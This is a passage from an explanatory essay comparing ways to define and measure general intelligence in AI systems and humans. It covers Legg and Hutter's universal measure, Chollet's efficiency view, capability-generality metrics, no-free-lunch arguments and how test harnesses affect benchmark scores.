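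This is the pluralists' objection about how much a desert should count relative to a forest. The formula assigns a weight to each, but the choice of machine determines those weights.

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for following it. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series supports this criticism to some extent, because it shows that testers regard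 the simple answer as the intelligent one, which is no reason to think that simple environments matter more.

Despite these problems, the measure does not simply favour humans. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, as one would hope, and ranks below a program that merely records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Legg and Hutter also suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs.

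Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no computer can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by testing learning programs in randomly generated environments. Their ranking of the programs depends on the programming language they chose for those environments.

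### Learning from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring only how well a system performs, because a developer can give it any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If one program masters a new video game after 20 rounds and another after 20 million, they may end up with the same score, but the first learned far more from each round.

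Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what a system already knew, how much it practised, and how much new situations differ from those it practised on.

He distinguishes between the system that learns and the program it produces. During training, the program responds to one situation after another, and the system uses feedback on the responses to write a better program. The final version must then handle new situations without further help. A method for training neural networks is an intelligent system in this sense, while a network that has learned to play one game is a program that the method produced. By this standard, most of the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who built it.

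To compare two learners fairly, a tester has to know what each of them started with. Chollet wants tests for people and machines to assume only what humans know from birth. His list, taken from developmental psychology, includes the assumptions that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. He would exclude words and even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean. Zambian children did worse on printed puzzles than on the same puzzles made from familiar objects, and a computer that had never encountered an arrow would have a similar disadvantage.

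Chollet openly measures intelligence against a human standard. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and that researchers can currently run meaningful tests only on problems people care about. He agrees with critics that his measure is parochial but doesn't consider this a defect. Units originally based on the human body, such as the inch and the foot, can also measure other things.

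Legg and Hutter do not think efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet is mainly concerned with experience. Legg and Hutter's own formula favours fast learners, since an agent that takes longer to understand an environment usually collects less reward there.

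The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Most people would consider an elderly doctor who recognises rare diseases intelligent, even if the doctor is slow to learn new computer systems.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave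 out six broad abilities that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and test ten others, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
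| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models may do much better, but the table also shows that the overall result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its speed would give it nine points towards general intelligence, even though it could remember nothing between sessions.

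*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that this happens because the total is an arithmetic mean, so strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero. With that average, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 0% and GPT-4 would also score 0%, which would hide all the progress between them. A system with full marks for every ability would score 100% either way, so the choice of average has a large effect on how close AGI appears to be without changing what counts as AGI.

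Tests designed for people may not measure the same things in machines. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, so a short test provides some information about abilities it doesn't cover. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could consist of special-purpose algorithms for common IQ questions and be almost useless at anything else. The table shows a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, whereas an adult with full marks in mathematics can nearly always remember what happened yesterday.

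Words for human mental abilities may not mean the same thing when applied to AI. Chen's example is memory, which we can add to a computer but not to a person. If a developer gives a model a searchable file of its past conversations, it is debatable whether the model now has long-term memory or only the equivalent of a good notebook.

### Separating generality from capability

Two very different agents can both score 50% on a test. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, with ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One agent solves every task at the five easiest levels and none of the others. The other solves five tasks at each level, so it fails many easy tasks but solves some of the hardest.

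In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) measure an agent's capability and generality separately. They plot the agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the more abruptly the curve falls, the more general the agent is. Two agents can therefore have the same capability but differ in generality.

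Unlike g, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure can be calculated for a single agent. They applied it to humans, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality do not always go together. An agent can be highly capable but very specialised, or general but weak.

The result depends on how researchers measure difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise. If difficulty means the share of people who fail, multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard and recognising a friend's face is easy. If it means the amount of computation required, recognising the face is harder. A machine that can do the multiplication but not recognise the face therefore has a strange gap in its abilities only by the first measure.

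An environment's complexity is a poor substitute for its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a very complicated structure, which would have high complexity in their formula. But it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that did nothing would succeed.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics say that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence. David Wolpert proved these theorems in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready.

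Suppose a forager wants to know which of three neighbouring fields have mushrooms. Each field either has them or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. The forager checks the first two fields and has to guess about the third. One rule is to guess that the third field matches the second, and another is to guess the opposite.

| Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | "Same as field 2" | "Opposite of field 2" |
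|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and so is any other rule. Whatever the forager finds in the first two fields, exactly two possibilities remain, and they differ in the third. So if all eight cases are equally likely, no rule can predict the third field better than a coin toss.

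Mushrooms don't grow like that, because neighbouring fields tend to have similar soil. Suppose all three fields have mushrooms 40% of the time, none do 40% of the time, and the other six possibilities share the remaining 20% equally. The first rule is then right 87% of the time and the second 13%.

The theorem therefore applies only if every possible pattern is equally likely. In a world like that, experience would be useless and no bee could learn which flowers contain nectar. Legg and Hutter reply to the critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because the measure gives some environments more weight than others.

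The theorem does show that learning requires assumptions about the world. Chollet concludes from this that our inborn assumptions, such as that objects persist, enable us to learn quickly rather than limit us. An agent can be general only across worlds where its assumptions are roughly true. But some assumptions hold almost everywhere on Earth, so an agent that relies on them can still be very general by any ordinary standard.

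### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Two prominent AI researchers disagree publicly about whether humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun thinks humans don't. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others, argues that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer, and people are also poor at tasks such as echolocation.

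Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this argument in December 2025, saying that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes him calling brains "extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he means that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

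They are right that a brain can store only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that responds to 100 yes-or-no inputs must give an answer for about a million trillion trillion combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list all the answers, and no brain or computer has room for them. By this standard, nothing that could ever exist is general, and a person is no more general than a fly, whereas a useful definition has to distinguish between the two.

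Hassabis's argument about what is computable has the same weakness. With unlimited time and memory, a machine that tried every program in turn would solve any solvable problem whose answer it could check. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, because it would take far too long to solve anything interesting. If people are more general than such a machine, it must be because of how much they can learn with limited time and memory.

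The chess example is about how well people do one thing, not how many things they can learn to do. Carlsen can also drive, cook and speak several languages, which no chess program can. Echolocation is an even weaker example, since some blind people have learned to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

The paper is more convincing about terminology. If a definition covers only what humans can do, "human-level" would be clearer than "general". Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea but doesn't use humans as the reference point. However, they don't specify which tasks are useful, so the problem of choosing weights returns.

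They also argue that specialised systems will beat general ones because a general system must spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost none for each. That would be true if every task needed its own share, but a child who has learned to add can do infinitely many sums with one method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town. If the town has 20 places to visit, Beth doesn't have to learn a separate route for each of the 190 pairs of places.

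Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. The chess computer Deep Blue could not play draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, are more general because they also led to programs that play excellent chess and Atari games. People are much more general still, though not universal. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. They admit that they cannot turn this into a formal definition, because they don't know how to count challenges and environments.

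This is less precise than Legg and Hutter's formula, but it fits the evidence better than LeCun's or Hassabis's position. People can be specialised compared with all possible minds and very general compared with every other animal we know of.

### Which comparisons need no weights

Degrees of generality need not form a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that goals and environments are so varied that any method of combining them into one number is arbitrary, because for every formula that puts a system at a certain level, another equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

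Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses combine in ways unfamiliar to us. For example, changes to a photograph that people can't see may cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it. They cite experiments suggesting that the program is responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice, whereas some critics regard such mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They therefore think that one absurd error or one excellent IQ score is weak evidence about a system's other abilities.

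This is good advice about machines, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel overstate their case when they cite poor correlations between human skills. Scores on different mental tests do correlate in humans, so a single score loses less information about a person than about an AI system.

We can also rank some agents without choosing weights. In the earlier example, agents A and B were hard to rank because each did better in one environment. If agent C scored 0.7 and 1.0, it would rank above both, whatever weights or reference machine we chose. Legg and Hutter rank some simple learning programs in a similar way, by showing that one can exploit every pattern another can, and more. Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor may come close to this when the new model is at least as good at nearly everything. Comparing a person with an AI system rarely does, because each is better at some things. So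 calling one model more intelligent than another can be fairly objective, even if calling a model more intelligent than a person is not.

Where weights do matter, someone's values influence them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that definitions of AGI contain social and political choices that researchers often present as technical ones. For instance, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent, would probably count for little under this definition.

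Hendrycks and colleagues instead use a well-educated adult as their standard. Their sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna and the American civil rights movement, and their test of cultural knowledge includes naming the president of the United States. A Kenyan villager who knew every medicinal plant in the area would get little credit for that knowledge. The criticism that IQ tests reflect the culture of the people who design them therefore applies to this test too.

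The results are still factual even though they depend on these choices. Statisticians decide which goods to include in a measure of inflation, and someone who spends most of their income on rent could reasonably want a different selection. But once they have decided, whether prices rose is a matter of fact. Similarly, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 on the questions that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that we should ask who chose the questions, especially if a company or government intends to act on the score.

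### One model with two scores

Researchers who agree on the tasks may still disagree about what those tasks measure. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, humans can solve all of the games.

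Suppose an AI model scores 60% on such games with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 95% with a harness designed by the model's own developer. A harness gives the model its observations, passes on its actions and helps determine how much of the earlier play it can still access. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the developer's harness has extra features for keeping track of long tasks.

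Both scores can be correct under Legg and Hutter's definition, in which an agent is whatever turns a history of observations and rewards into actions. The same model with a different harness is therefore a different agent, much as a detective with a notebook may solve cases that the same detective could not solve without one. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all use the same harness. The other score is closer to what the model can achieve with tools its developer chose.

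Chollet's definition also raises the question of how much the designers of the harness contributed. If its features help with any long task, they are like a better memory, and it seems fair to count them as part of the system. If they work mainly because the designers knew what kind of games to expect, the designers deserve some of the credit, as with Deep Blue. By Chollet's rule, testers should state exactly what knowledge the system starts with, but this is hard to do when it has learned from a large part of the internet.

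Even a perfect score would not show that the model has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. Efficient learning in small games is good evidence of general intelligence only if it predicts efficient learning elsewhere. Bognár and colleagues checked something similar in dogs by giving them a separate learning task. Researchers could do the same for an AI model by testing it with both harnesses on unfamiliar tasks unrelated to games and seeing whether the gap between the scores remains.
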